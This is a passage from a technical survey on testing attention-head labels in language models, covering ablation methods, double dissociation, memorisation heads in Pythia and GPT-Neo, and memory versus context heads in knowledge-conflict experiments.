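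## Switching heads off to test their labels

If a model needs a head to recall memorised text, removing that head should stop the recall. This is the most direct test of a label, but the result depends on how the researcher removes the head, which other heads they remove for comparison, and how the removal affects later layers. The strongest result for verbatim recall comes from Pythia-1B, where removing one head stops most recitation, though it is still unclear whether that head is specific to recall.

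### Ways to switch a head off

The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces the head's output with zeros. Ma and colleagues instead multiplied the output by 0.001, which has nearly the same effect.

To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its output before the multiplication by $W_O$. An attention layer usually returns a single vector, after $W_O$ has combined the outputs of all its heads. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 numbers and the layer has 12 heads, so a researcher might mistakenly zero the first 64 numbers in the code to remove the first head. Huang points out that this does not work, because $W_O$ has already mixed contributions from different heads into each number. The mistake can spoil the test, since it removes part of the whole layer's output and leaves most of the head's contribution in place.

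Even a correct zero ablation can remove too much. Suppose one number in a head's output is always between 9 and 11, and only its variation around 10 carries information. Zeroing it removes the variation but also gives later layers a value far outside the range they trained on. The model may then fail at tasks that don't need the head's information.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, which is 10 in this example. This removes the variation and keeps the constant part. The choice of prompts matters because if a head writes the same "look up a fact" signal on every recall prompt, an average over recall prompts will contain that signal, and the head will look unimportant.

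Other methods change where a head reads. Gema and colleagues averaged the heads' queries in their LOCOS tests, which left the heads attending roughly evenly. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) made every position attend only to itself, because zeroing a whole attention layer can make a model produce gibberish. This replacement is not neutral for a head that normally attends to a sink, because such a head usually writes almost nothing but may start to write something when it has to read its own position.

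A researcher can also hold attention weights fixed. If a head keeps its weights and only its value vectors are replaced, the experiment tests what the head writes without changing where it reads. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, set one head's attention weights to zero and kept the original attention of all the others. Fixing the other heads' attention prevents the zeroed head from changing where later heads read, but it also hides some real effects, such as those of the steering heads in the Mary and John circuit.

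Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output from another prompt. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used it in both directions. Their main prompt $x^{E}$ gives a website's domain name and IP address and asks for one of them. The control prompt $x^{C}$ has the same record but asks for the website's category. If $O_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $y$ is the first token of the right answer to the main prompt, the head's necessity $N$ and sufficiency $S$ are

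$$N(h) = \log p(y \mid x^{E}) - \log p(y \mid x^{E};\, O_h \leftarrow O_h^{C})$$

$$S(h) = \log p(y \mid x^{C};\, O_h \leftarrow O_h^{E}) - \log p(y \mid x^{C})$$

Suppose patching lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.40 on the main prompt. The head's necessity is then ln 2, or 0.69. If patching in the other direction raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.004, the head's sufficiency is ln 4, or 1.39. The sufficiency score is larger even though the right answer is still very unlikely after patching.

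Patching can also harm the model's performance by adding information. A head's output from the control prompt may carry an instruction to name the category, which would compete with the right answer. If both prompts require the same operation, however, swapping the outputs changes little and the test misses the head.

### What a convincing result looks like

The standard of proof is a double dissociation, a concept from the study of brain injuries. Removing one set of heads must harm only one task, and removing another set must harm only the other. The invented figures below show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

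| Heads removed | Reciting memorised text | Composing new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 supposed recall heads | −60 | −4 |
| 20 supposed composing heads | −5 | −55 |

The top row alone would be weak evidence. A recitation fails if a single token is wrong, while a short composed answer may still be correct after a lot of damage, so any general disturbance could produce that row. The bottom row makes this explanation unlikely, because there composition is damaged and recitation is not.

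The test needs three further checks. Removing random sets of 20 heads should have much smaller effects than the drops in the table. The model should still predict ordinary text about as well as it does with all its heads on. The researcher should test heads singly and in groups, because other heads may take over when one is missing.

Kadir and colleagues build a comparison between tasks into their score for single heads. If $\Delta$ is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer when a head is removed, its selectivity is

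$$\text{Sel}(h) = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\Delta_{1} + \Delta_{2} + \Delta_{3}\right)$$

where the three subtracted terms come from control tasks. A head with a fall of 1.2 on the target and falls of 0.3, 0.6 and 0 on the controls scores 0.9. But a head that ruins everything, with a fall of 5.0 on the target and 4.0 on each control, scores 1.0. Kadir and colleagues require only a positive score, so a generally important head can pass.

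Real results rarely fill all four cells of the table. The masking experiment by Ma and colleagues comes closest, separating recall from prompt retrieval in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama3.1-8B. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by whether they mainly combine information or mainly preserve it. Reasoning accuracy fell faster when the researchers removed the combining heads first than when they first removed preserving heads or random ones. This supports the label "composing head", but reasoning accuracy covers only the right-hand column of the table.

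Removing two different sets of heads can also have different effects even when the sets share many heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's storytelling resemble that of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, two language disorders. Across 13 pairs of sets, the two sets shared a median of 54% of their heads. Two random sets of 100 heads in a 1,000-head model would share about 10 heads, or 10%. A difference in symptoms therefore does not show that a model has two separate groups of heads.

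### How many random heads to compare

A preliminary test in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) shows why a chosen head should be compared with more than a few random heads. Removing one chosen head from a 7B model cut accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 68.8% to 1.4%. Removing either of two random heads from early layers made almost no difference, but removing a third random head lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. The paper draws no causal conclusion and recommends comparing the chosen head with 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers. It also recommends checking whether the model still writes answers in the expected format, because a model that can still reason would also fail the test if it no longer formatted its answers correctly.

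The number of random draws limits how strong the evidence can be. If the chosen set does more damage than all $N$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

With three random draws of heads for comparison, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 draws. Huang used 1,000 draws from the whole model and 1,000 matched by layer. Switching off the heads chosen for the copying task did more damage than switching off the heads in either group, with a p-value of 0.001.

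Matching by layer matters because removing heads from some layers does more damage than removing them from others, whatever the task. *Start Making Sense(s)* compares heads within the same layer of Pythia-14M. In the fully trained model, removing heads that attend to the words clarifying an ambiguous noun did no more damage than removing other heads in that layer.

Models also differ in how well they tolerate losing random heads. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses mean ablation on 8 to 64 heads at a time. In Qwen3, removing heads with a labelled role lowered accuracy much more than removing random heads without one. In Llama3.1, the damage had already levelled off at 8 heads, so the test could not separate the roles. Mistral did badly even when the researchers removed random heads.

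If switching off a set of heads does more damage than switching off random sets, that set matters, but other sets may matter too. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined neurons whose activity predicts false answers. Changing these neurons affected the model more than changing random ones, but the method did not identify a unique set.

### The origin of the "memorisation head"

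The idea of a single head for verbatim recall comes from *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, by Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024). They studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Given the first 50 tokens of 100-token training passages, the model completed 442 passages exactly. For comparison, they used 12,422 passages on which it went wrong after at most 10 correct tokens.

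They then calculated gradients, which measure how much the model's loss would change if each weight changed slightly. To separate memorisation from general ability, they used an objective that makes a memorised passage less likely while keeping the model's predictions on other passages the same. The largest gradients were in the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1. (Layer numbers start at 0, so this is the second layer.)

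The head attends mostly to rare words. In a newsletter notice, for example, it attends to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". Replacing "email" with a random token made the model go wrong 45 tokens earlier, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might combine a passage's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest.

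However, they did not test the label by switching the head off. Their evidence that the head attends to rare words is a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and word frequency, measured over memorised and non-memorised passages together. A head that attends to rare words in all text may serve many purposes, since rare words are usually the most informative about a text's subject.

To test the gradients, Stoehr and colleagues fine-tuned only the 0.1% of the model's weights with the largest gradients, choosing from all layers rather than just this head. The model forgot more of the memorised passages, and less of the other text, than when they fine-tuned every weight. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. This shows that the gradients identified useful weights, but not that one head controls recitation. They also tried activation patching, which identified other components.

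### One head in Pythia-1B

Eichin and colleagues switched heads off. For each Pythia model, they used 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences, leaving out code and repeating patterns. They also used 64 control sequences that the model does not complete exactly.

They had found that sequences the model recites tend to push its weights in similar directions during training. Early in training, this agreement came largely from attention in the lower layers, which suggested a shared mechanism. Because their method scored whole attention layers rather than individual heads, they zeroed the weights of each head in turn in the three attention layers with the strongest agreement.

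Zeroing most heads made little difference. In Pythia-1B, however, zeroing head 0 of layer 0 left only 6 of the 64 sequences extractable, 5 recited and 1 recollected. Loss on the control text rose by about 0.25, which corresponds to a 28% rise in perplexity ($e^{0.25} = 1.28$).

The intact model did not recite all 64 sequences either. Between 10% and 20% of the sequences sampled from the public list failed the extractability check before any ablation, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. If the same share failed here, ablation reduced the number of recited sequences from between 51 and 58 to 6, which is still a drop of about 90%.

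Eichin and colleagues report that removing a single head can have this effect in models with up to 1 billion parameters. They found no such head in models with 1.4 billion or more, and suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies.

The search might explain part of this difference. In the larger models, the strongest agreement between sequences moves to higher layers, so a search of the top three layers may have skipped the first layer. The heads also differ in size. Pythia-1B has 8 heads per layer, while Pythia-1.4B has 16 in a layer of the same width, so removing one head from Pythia-1B removes twice as large a share of the layer.

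Eichin and colleagues also tried a more precise edit, which did less damage. They zeroed the individual weights that had contributed most to memorisation during training. In Pythia-1B, zeroing as few as 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings (about 16,000 weights, compared with about 2 million in one head) stopped recitation of the sample. The smaller edits raised control loss by less than 0.1. Most of the zeroed weights were in attention layers. Recitation may therefore depend on a small part of the attention weights, which would make a whole head too coarse a unit. But they chose the weights using the same 64 sequences they tested, so the model might still recite other memorised texts.

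Stoehr and colleagues fine-tuned weights from the whole model, but Eichin and colleagues, who compare that study's result with their own, describe them as removing memorisation by fine-tuning one attention head. Both studies found that low-layer attention is involved, but only the Pythia study shows the effect of removing a head.

### A recall head or a general supplier?

The damage may occur because the head is in the first layer, as with the high-entropy heads that Chen and colleagues masked. Removing the head distorts the input to later layers, which might stop recitation even if the head has no special role in recall.

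The rise in control loss fits this reading, and so does the fragility of exact recitation, which also complicated the pruning results. If errors were independent, a per-token accuracy of 93% would leave only about 10% of the sequences extractable, close to the share that survived.

However, position alone does not explain it. The search included head 0, so it must have covered the other seven heads in layer 0. Those heads also feed every later layer, yet most of the heads in the search had little effect on recitation. Either head 0 has a special role in recall, or it does more general work than its neighbours.

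To separate these explanations, researchers could add noise to other heads until loss on the control text rises by the same 0.25, then count the sequences the model can still recite. If it can recite only about six, recitation is simply fragile. If it can recite 40, head 0 matters more for recitation than its general effect would predict. Researchers would also need to test composition, which Eichin and colleagues did not, because the control loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, not whether it can still combine two facts from a prompt.

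### Bypassing whole attention layers

Menta and colleagues found the opposite pattern by depth. They took six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters and made every position attend only to itself in one attention layer at a time. For each model family, they used 15,000 training passages that the models mostly completed exactly.

Bypassing attention in the last quarter of the layers sharply reduced recitation and had little effect on most benchmarks. Bypassing early layers almost eliminated recitation, but the models could no longer write coherent text and did no better than guessing on the benchmarks. The effect of bypassing a single late layer was smaller in larger models. Bypassing all the layers in the last quarter brought exact recitation close to zero and harmed other abilities less than bypassing any other quarter did.

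Menta and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on how much the bypass changes the last position's vector. For one layer, ignoring a small approximation error, the change $D$ satisfies

$$\lVert D \rVert \le (1 + \lVert W \rVert)\, M\, (1 - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight from the last position to itself, $M$ is the largest distance between its vector and that of any other position, and $W$ is a linear approximation of the MLP layer. If $\alpha$ is already 0.95, the bypass can change little. The next layer can then multiply the change by up to $(1 + \lVert W' \rVert)(1 + \alpha')$, where $W'$ and $\alpha'$ are the values of $W$ and $\alpha$ for that layer. With $\lVert W' \rVert = 0.5$ and $\alpha' = 0.2$, the factor is 1.8, and ten such layers could multiply a change by more than 350.

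These are upper limits, so they allow early changes to grow but don't show that those changes do grow. The derivation also assumes that only the last position's vector has changed, but the bypass affects every position.

Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the later layers is mainly responsible for memorisation. But bypassing early layers stopped recitation too, so their results support only the narrower claim that bypassing attention in the later layers stops recitation without much other harm. No bypass harmed reasoning while sparing recitation, so this is a single dissociation. The benchmarks that held up best, PIQA and ARC-Easy, are multiple-choice tests of everyday physics and school science. A slightly damaged model can still choose the right option when it can no longer reproduce 32 tokens exactly.

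Dentan and colleagues note that these results differ from earlier work, which emphasised the lower layers. Both can be right if early heads help to form the cue for a memorised text and later heads help to produce its next token. Interrupting either stage would then stop the recitation. But the bypass removes all the heads in a layer together, so it cannot identify individual recall heads.

### Testing the search methods on planted text

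Nobody knows in advance where a model stored a passage of natural text. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) therefore stored sentences in known places. They took 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each definition, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the weight vectors in the MLP layers and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then checked how many of the corresponding neurons each search method found.

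In a second test, they used sequences that the models had memorised naturally. They switched off the neurons that each method selected for one sequence, then measured accuracy on that sequence and on the other memorised ones. The table shows the results for Pythia-2.8B.

| Search method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy on the target sequence | Accuracy on other memorised sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
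| Learned on-off mask (Hard Concrete) | 48.5% | −53.2 | −10.5 |
| Learned graded mask (Slimming) | 48.3% | −45.1 | −7.0 |
| Gradients (Integrated Gradients) | 18.0% | −30.3 | −2.1 |
| Switching off one neuron at a time | 16.5% | −25.9 | −2.5 |
| Size of activation | 21.6% | −25.5 | −6.1 |
| Random choice | 0.1% | −0.3 | −0.3 |

(For planted text, Chang and colleagues trained 0.1% of the weight vectors and each method selected 0.1% of the neurons. For natural text, they switched off 0.5%. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.)

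Every method did far better than chance, but none found a set of neurons used only for the target sequence. Switching off the neurons for one postal address also damaged recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar overlap. Related texts may share neurons, so this overlap is not necessarily an error in the search.

The two methods that learn a mask for many neurons together did best in both tests. Switching off neurons one at a time did much worse, even though it measures each neuron's effect directly. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing one neuron does not reliably predict the effect of removing many.

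They also provide evidence for the rival reading of head 0. Switching off neurons in the bottom layer harmed recall of all the memorised sequences, so they excluded that layer from their main test. Switching off the same number of neurons across the remaining layers erased the target sequence better than switching them off in a single layer.

These tests cover only MLP neurons. Researchers could plant text in attention heads in the same way, by training the weights of a few chosen heads and freezing everything else. They could then check whether attention entropy, comparisons between tasks or logit contributions pick out those heads.

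### When activity and effect disagree

Kadir and colleagues compared a measure of heads' activity with the effect of ablating them in five models. The task was prompt retrieval, since the answer was in the record given in the prompt. They filtered the heads for necessity, sufficiency and selectivity, and removed those that reacted to network vocabulary alone, which left one to nine heads per model.

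They then ranked the "neurons" in these heads, meaning the individual numbers in each head's output, in two ways. The causal ranking used how much the right answer's log-probability fell when they zeroed a neuron. The correlational ranking used information gain, which measures how well a neuron's activity distinguishes prompts that ask for a domain name or IP address from ordinary ones. They also trained a detector on the top neuron in the causal ranking and tested it on records from another source. An AUC of 1 means the detector scores every record prompt above every other prompt, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

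| Model | Heads kept | Top neuron in the two rankings | AUC on original data | AUC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |

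The two rankings selected the same neuron only in Qwen3.5-4B. In Qwen3-8B they necessarily selected the same head, because only one was left. Even the shared neuron in Qwen3.5-4B did little better than chance on new records. Detectors that used the whole output of the selected heads did much better, with AUCs of at least 0.971 on those records.

The detectors also had a flaw despite their high accuracy. Before the last filter was applied, they flagged every retrieval question that came without a record, so they were responding to the wording of the question. The filter fixed this in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models. A test on held-out data from the same source did not reveal the problem.

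### Backup heads and knock-on damage

Removing a head can have a small effect because another head takes over. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in the Mary and John circuit, where some heads copy the name mainly after the Name Movers are removed.

Suppose head A adds 3.0 to the right answer's logit and head B adds 0.2. When A is missing, B's contribution rises to 2.7. The results of removing them would be:

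| Heads removed | Combined contribution | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | – |
| A | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 3.2 |

If only one head were switched off at a time, neither would seem to matter much, although together they supply the whole 3.2. Backup heads may partly explain why Eichin and colleagues found no decisive head in the larger Pythia models. They may also be why pruning can remove many heads without harming a benchmark score.

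To find such groups, Kadir and colleagues also ran a search that builds a set one head at a time, each time adding the head whose removal does the most extra damage given the heads already missing. In each model, the resulting set shared only 3 to 5 heads with the 20 they had chosen by testing heads separately, yet removing it did as much damage. The search can still miss a backup head, because it considers only the 30 heads with the largest individual effects, and head B might not be among them.

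Group tests can also mislead in the other direction, by making every head in a set look essential. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, leaving a single head out of a set undid the set's effect for 4,484 of 4,600 heads. But the researchers had built each set by discarding heads for as long as the effect lasted, so nearly every remaining head was bound to be necessary. Discarding heads in another order might have left a different set.

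Knock-on damage makes a head look more important than it is. Part of it comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component uses it. For example, normalising the vector (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If a head supplied the 4, removing the head leaves (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0). Later layers then receive a first number 1.67 times as large as before, although the head contributed nothing to it.

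One way to separate these effects is to remove the head twice, first letting later layers react and then holding their outputs at the values from the intact run. In the example with heads A and B, removing A reduces performance by 0.5 when B can react and by 3.0 when it cannot, so the difference of 2.5 is due to the backup. If removing a head reduces performance by 4.0 when later layers can react but only 0.1 when they cannot, nearly all its effect passes through them. This could be composition, as in the chain from Ann to Eve, or knock-on damage. Replacing the head's output with one of similar size from an unrelated prompt can help tell them apart. If the model then performs normally, later layers needed a signal of the usual size but not the information the head supplied.

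## Checking whether a label survives a change of prompt

Ablation shows whether a head matters on the prompts a researcher used, but a label such as "recall head" implies that the head does the same job on other prompts too. Researchers can check this with knowledge-conflict prompts, which contradict something the model learned in training. For example, a prompt might state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. If the model answers "Warsaw", it has used its weights, and if it answers "London", it has used the prompt. The researcher can then present the same false claim in a different way and see whether each head still pushes the model towards the same answer.

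### Scaling a single head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts. They calculated each head's logit contribution to the stored capital minus its contribution to the false one. From the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, they picked a "memory head" that favoured the stored capital and an "in-context head" that favoured the false one.

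They then multiplied each head's value vectors by a number $\alpha$. A value of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative value reverses its output. Suppose a head raises "Warsaw" by 2.0 relative to "London". Removing the head lowers "Warsaw" by 2.0, but setting $\alpha$ to −0.7 lowers it by 3.4, because the head's contribution changes from +2.0 to −1.4. Reversing a head is therefore a stronger intervention than removing it.

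Reversing the memory head raised the share of in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% (the paper's abstract says 88%) and cut stored answers from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the memory head or reversing the in-context head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of stored answers by only about 6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough to bring out stored answers, since MLP layers hold much of the knowledge.

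The intervention also increased the number of answers that began by restating the prompt's opening, "The capital of" followed by the country, from 7,961 to 57,440. A model that repeats the prompt's first sentence is likely to repeat the false capital at the end of it, so some of the effect may come from increased copying. The share of answers that named neither capital also fell, from 31% to about 10%, which accounts for about a third of the rise in in-context answers.

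The label "memory head" was also too broad. Yu and colleagues decomposed the head's OV matrix into the main directions it writes in, and found that many of these directions promoted geographical words, such as "Italian" and "Greek". When they applied the same scaling on CounterFact, a set of questions that also covers people, products and dates, both stored and in-context answers became less common and invalid answers became more common. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the head promotes place names on questions about capitals.

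### Locating memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) claimed more broadly that models contain memory heads, which promote the stored answer, and context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt. They studied eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, using only questions that each model could answer correctly without the false claim in the prompt.

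They scored the heads by path patching, which replaces one head's output while preventing the other heads from reacting. To score a possible context head:

1. Run the model on a conflict prompt, such as one stating that the capital of France is Rome, and record every head's output.
2. Replace "Rome" with a placeholder that carries no information, run the model again, and record the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt once more. Hold every head at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

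If $P(a_c)$ is the probability of the answer in the prompt and $P(a_m)$ that of the stored answer, the head's score is

$$S_c(h) = \bigl[P(a_c)-P(a_m)\bigr]_{\text{original}} - \bigl[P(a_c)-P(a_m)\bigr]_{\text{patched}}$$

averaged over prompts. Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.70 and "Paris" 0.20, and patching changes these to 0.50 and 0.35. The head scores 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. To score memory heads, Jin and colleagues replaced the country's name instead, in both the claim and the question, and measured the fall in the stored answer's lead.

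Holding the other heads fixed stops backup heads from hiding the effect of the head being tested. But it also hides any effect that head has through other heads, such as the effect of the steering heads in the Mary and John circuit.

Jin and colleagues then zeroed the heads that most strongly opposed the answer they wanted, usually about 5% of the total (60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL). On questions about capitals, zeroing heads that opposed the stored answer raised its average share from 49.7% to 93.7%. Zeroing heads that opposed the prompt's answer raised its share from 50.3% to 88.8%.

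They call the heads "universal" because heads chosen using questions about capitals also affected answers to other questions, but the size of the effect varied a lot. In GPT-2 XL, pruning raised the share of stored answers from 42.2% to 74.4% on official languages, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% on continents. In LLaMA2-13B, pruning halved the share of answers taken from the prompt on continent questions, from 93.3% to 45.4%, but raised the share of stored answers only from 5.6% to 11.9%. The remaining 43% were neither. Removing the heads that copy a false answer therefore does not always lead the model to recall the true one.

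A researcher who looks only at a model's answer can also mistake copying for recall. When Jin and colleagues put both the true claim and the false one in the prompt, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. They then blocked attention to different parts of the prompt and found that the model was copying the true capital from the sentence that stated it, rather than recalling it from the country's name.

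### When a passage supports the false claim

The conflict prompts used to find these heads stated the false claim in a single sentence. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) also put the claim in a fluent passage. One passage says the capital of France is Beijing and describes how Beijing's landmarks attract visitors to France. Gemma-2b named the right capital 94.1% of the time with no false claim, 15.1% with the claim in a single sentence, and 1.1% with the claim in a passage.

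They found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital in the single-sentence prompts, then removed each one in the passage prompts. The table shows the change in probability.

| Head removed | Single sentence: false capital | Single sentence: true capital | Passage: false capital | Passage: true capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
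| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call all four heads "context heads", but removing them made the false capital more likely in the single-sentence prompts, so Jin and colleagues would call them memory heads. Two of the four had the opposite effect in the passage prompts, where they acted as context heads.

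This test covered only four heads in one model and one kind of fact. A ceiling effect may explain part of the reversal. With a passage, the model was already nearly certain of the false capital, so almost any damage could make that answer less likely. Consistent with this, removing almost any attention or MLP layer made the true capital more likely in the passage prompts and less likely in prompts with no false claim. But a ceiling effect cannot explain all the results, because removing the other two heads raised the false capital's probability even further.

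Another problem was that removing more heads did not always help more. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one helped the model name the true capital in the passage prompts, then removed several together. The true capital's probability was 0.03 with all heads intact, 0.12 without the top head and 0.24 without the top three, but only 0.14 without the top ten, even though removing any of the ten by itself had helped.

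### One head with two functions

Li and colleagues explain both results by proposing that a single head can carry information from the prompt and stored knowledge, and that its input determines which dominates. They call this superposition and show how it could work in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer.

The first head copies the previous token, as in an induction circuit. The second can attend to the token it should copy, with an attention score of $C_1$, or to the subject of a stored fact, with a score of $C_2$. If $C_3$ and $C_4$ are the strengths with which it writes the copied and stored answers, the model gives the stored answer when

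$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

For example, let $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 2$. If we ignore all other tokens, the second head puts 0.73 of its attention on the token to copy and 0.27 on the subject. It therefore adds 0.73 to the copied answer and 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 to the stored one, so the copied answer wins.

Without the first head, the second cannot identify the token to copy, and $C_1$ falls to 0. Most of the second head's attention moves to the subject, and the head now favours the stored answer. If a researcher has already labelled it a context head and removes it too, neither answer gets any support.

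| Intervention | Added to the copied answer | Added to the stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Remove the first head | 0.27 | 1.46 |
| Remove both heads | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the first head and subtract the second head's original output | −0.46 | 0.92 |

Removing ten heads from Gemma-2b worked less well than removing three, possibly because some of the ten began to support the true capital once the others were gone.

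Li and colleagues prove that a head of this kind can handle both tasks and that training can produce one, under simplifying assumptions such as linear attention and a first layer that already works perfectly. They do not show that the heads that reversed in Gemma-2b have this structure. A head with a single function could also appear to reverse, for example if it directs later heads to a sentence that supports one answer in the first prompt and the other in the second.

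### Running the model twice

The last row of the table illustrates the method Li and colleagues propose, Just Run Twice (JuICE). They first scale each head up and down on four examples and keep only heads that help in all three settings: no false claim, a single sentence and a passage. From these they select the best 5 or 10, depending on the size of the model. They then run the model once without changes and save the selected heads' outputs. In a second run, they add or subtract multiples of the saved outputs. Because these outputs come from the unchanged run, they stay the same however the heads react to one another in the second.

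The next table compares this method with pruning and with a version that scales the same heads during a single run. It shows average accuracy on six kinds of fact, such as athletes' sports and books' authors, although all three methods used only capitals to select heads.

| Method | Gemma-2b, sentence | Gemma-2b, passage | Llama3-8B, sentence | Llama3-8B, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11.3% | 0.2% | 11.0% | 0.4% |
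| Pruning (Jin and colleagues) | 41.1% | 42.4% | 78.1% | 39.2% |
| Heads that help in all settings, one run | 59.4% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 73.7% |
| Heads that help in all settings, two runs | 75.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% | 84.7% |

In Llama3-8B, a single run gave most of the improvement over pruning on passages. This may be because the method chooses heads with consistent effects, although the single-run method can also amplify heads, which pruning cannot. In Gemma-2b, the second run added more.

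These results also give some evidence that labels can be stable. Some heads had a consistent effect in all three settings, and scaling them worked on facts about sports, books and companies. With randomly reworded prompts, the two-run method still reached about 71% accuracy in Llama3-8B on both single sentences and passages, compared with less than 2% without it. However, amplifying a head several times over shows how a researcher can use it to steer the model, and the head may do something different at its normal strength.

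### How much wording changes the answer

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated Yu and colleagues' test on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Their results concern which answer a model gives. They did not locate, scale or remove any heads, so their study neither confirms nor refutes the claims about memory and context heads.

They applied a logit lens to the models, which converts the residual stream after each layer into scores for possible next tokens. The preference for one capital became clear only in the second half of the layers. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that memory and context heads are in the later layers, but it does not show whether heads or MLP layers caused the preference.

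Two patterns held up well. Larger models tended to give more stored answers (correlation 0.53), and replacing the single sentence with a supporting passage increased in-context answers in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 percentage points. Yu and colleagues had also found that models gave more stored answers for countries mentioned more often in the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues found clear support for this in 17 of the 31 models, but no effect in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. They estimated frequency from general word counts because most of the training data was not public.

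Further training after pretraining had different effects in different model families. It lowered the share of stored answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, training to follow instructions raised the share by 20.9 points, while training to reason lowered it by 5.0.

Wording had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital when the false claim was followed by an ordinary question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt instead ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". The largest effect of wording is listed as 80 points in the abstract but 95 in the detailed results. In the GPT-2 models, the five wordings tested changed the share of stored answers by only 7 to 16 points.

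Fouilhé and colleagues did not test heads, but their findings matter for such tests. Qwen3-14B gave no stored answers to the ordinary question, so removing a memory head could not have reduced their number. With the "Of course" wording, removing the same head might reduce it sharply.

The model must also have memorised the fact. When the prompt contained no false claim, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the books' authors. If such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, it has no stored answer to override. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out questions that a model could not answer from memory.

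Changes that should not matter also had large effects. Adding 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of in-context answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%. In the smallest Ministral-3 base model, the same addition lowered the share by 38.8 percentage points. Moving the false claim after the added text, right before the question, cut the share in Pythia-2.8B from 92.5% to 40.7%. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that this drop is hard to explain if induction heads simply favour recent text.

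In another test, they changed the claim to say that the false city was *not* the capital. Pythia-12B then ranked that city above the true capital in 9% of prompts, down from 51%. Pythia-160M did so in 97%, up from 96%. A head in the smaller model that copies the city's name would be labelled a context head, even though the model's output does not reflect what the prompt says about the city.

### Prompt-retrieval heads change from token to token

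A head's activity can also change while the model is writing a single answer. Wu and colleagues identified prompt-retrieval heads by averaging their copying over many tests. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, measured copying separately for each generated token. They hid a sentence containing a random identifier in a long text and asked the model to repeat the identifier. Because it was random, the model could not have recalled it from training. They counted a head as active at a generation step if it copied a token from the hidden sentence.

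In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 were active at least once. Lin and colleagues compared the active sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The similarity between consecutive tokens averaged 0.28, so two sets of 13 heads would share only about six.

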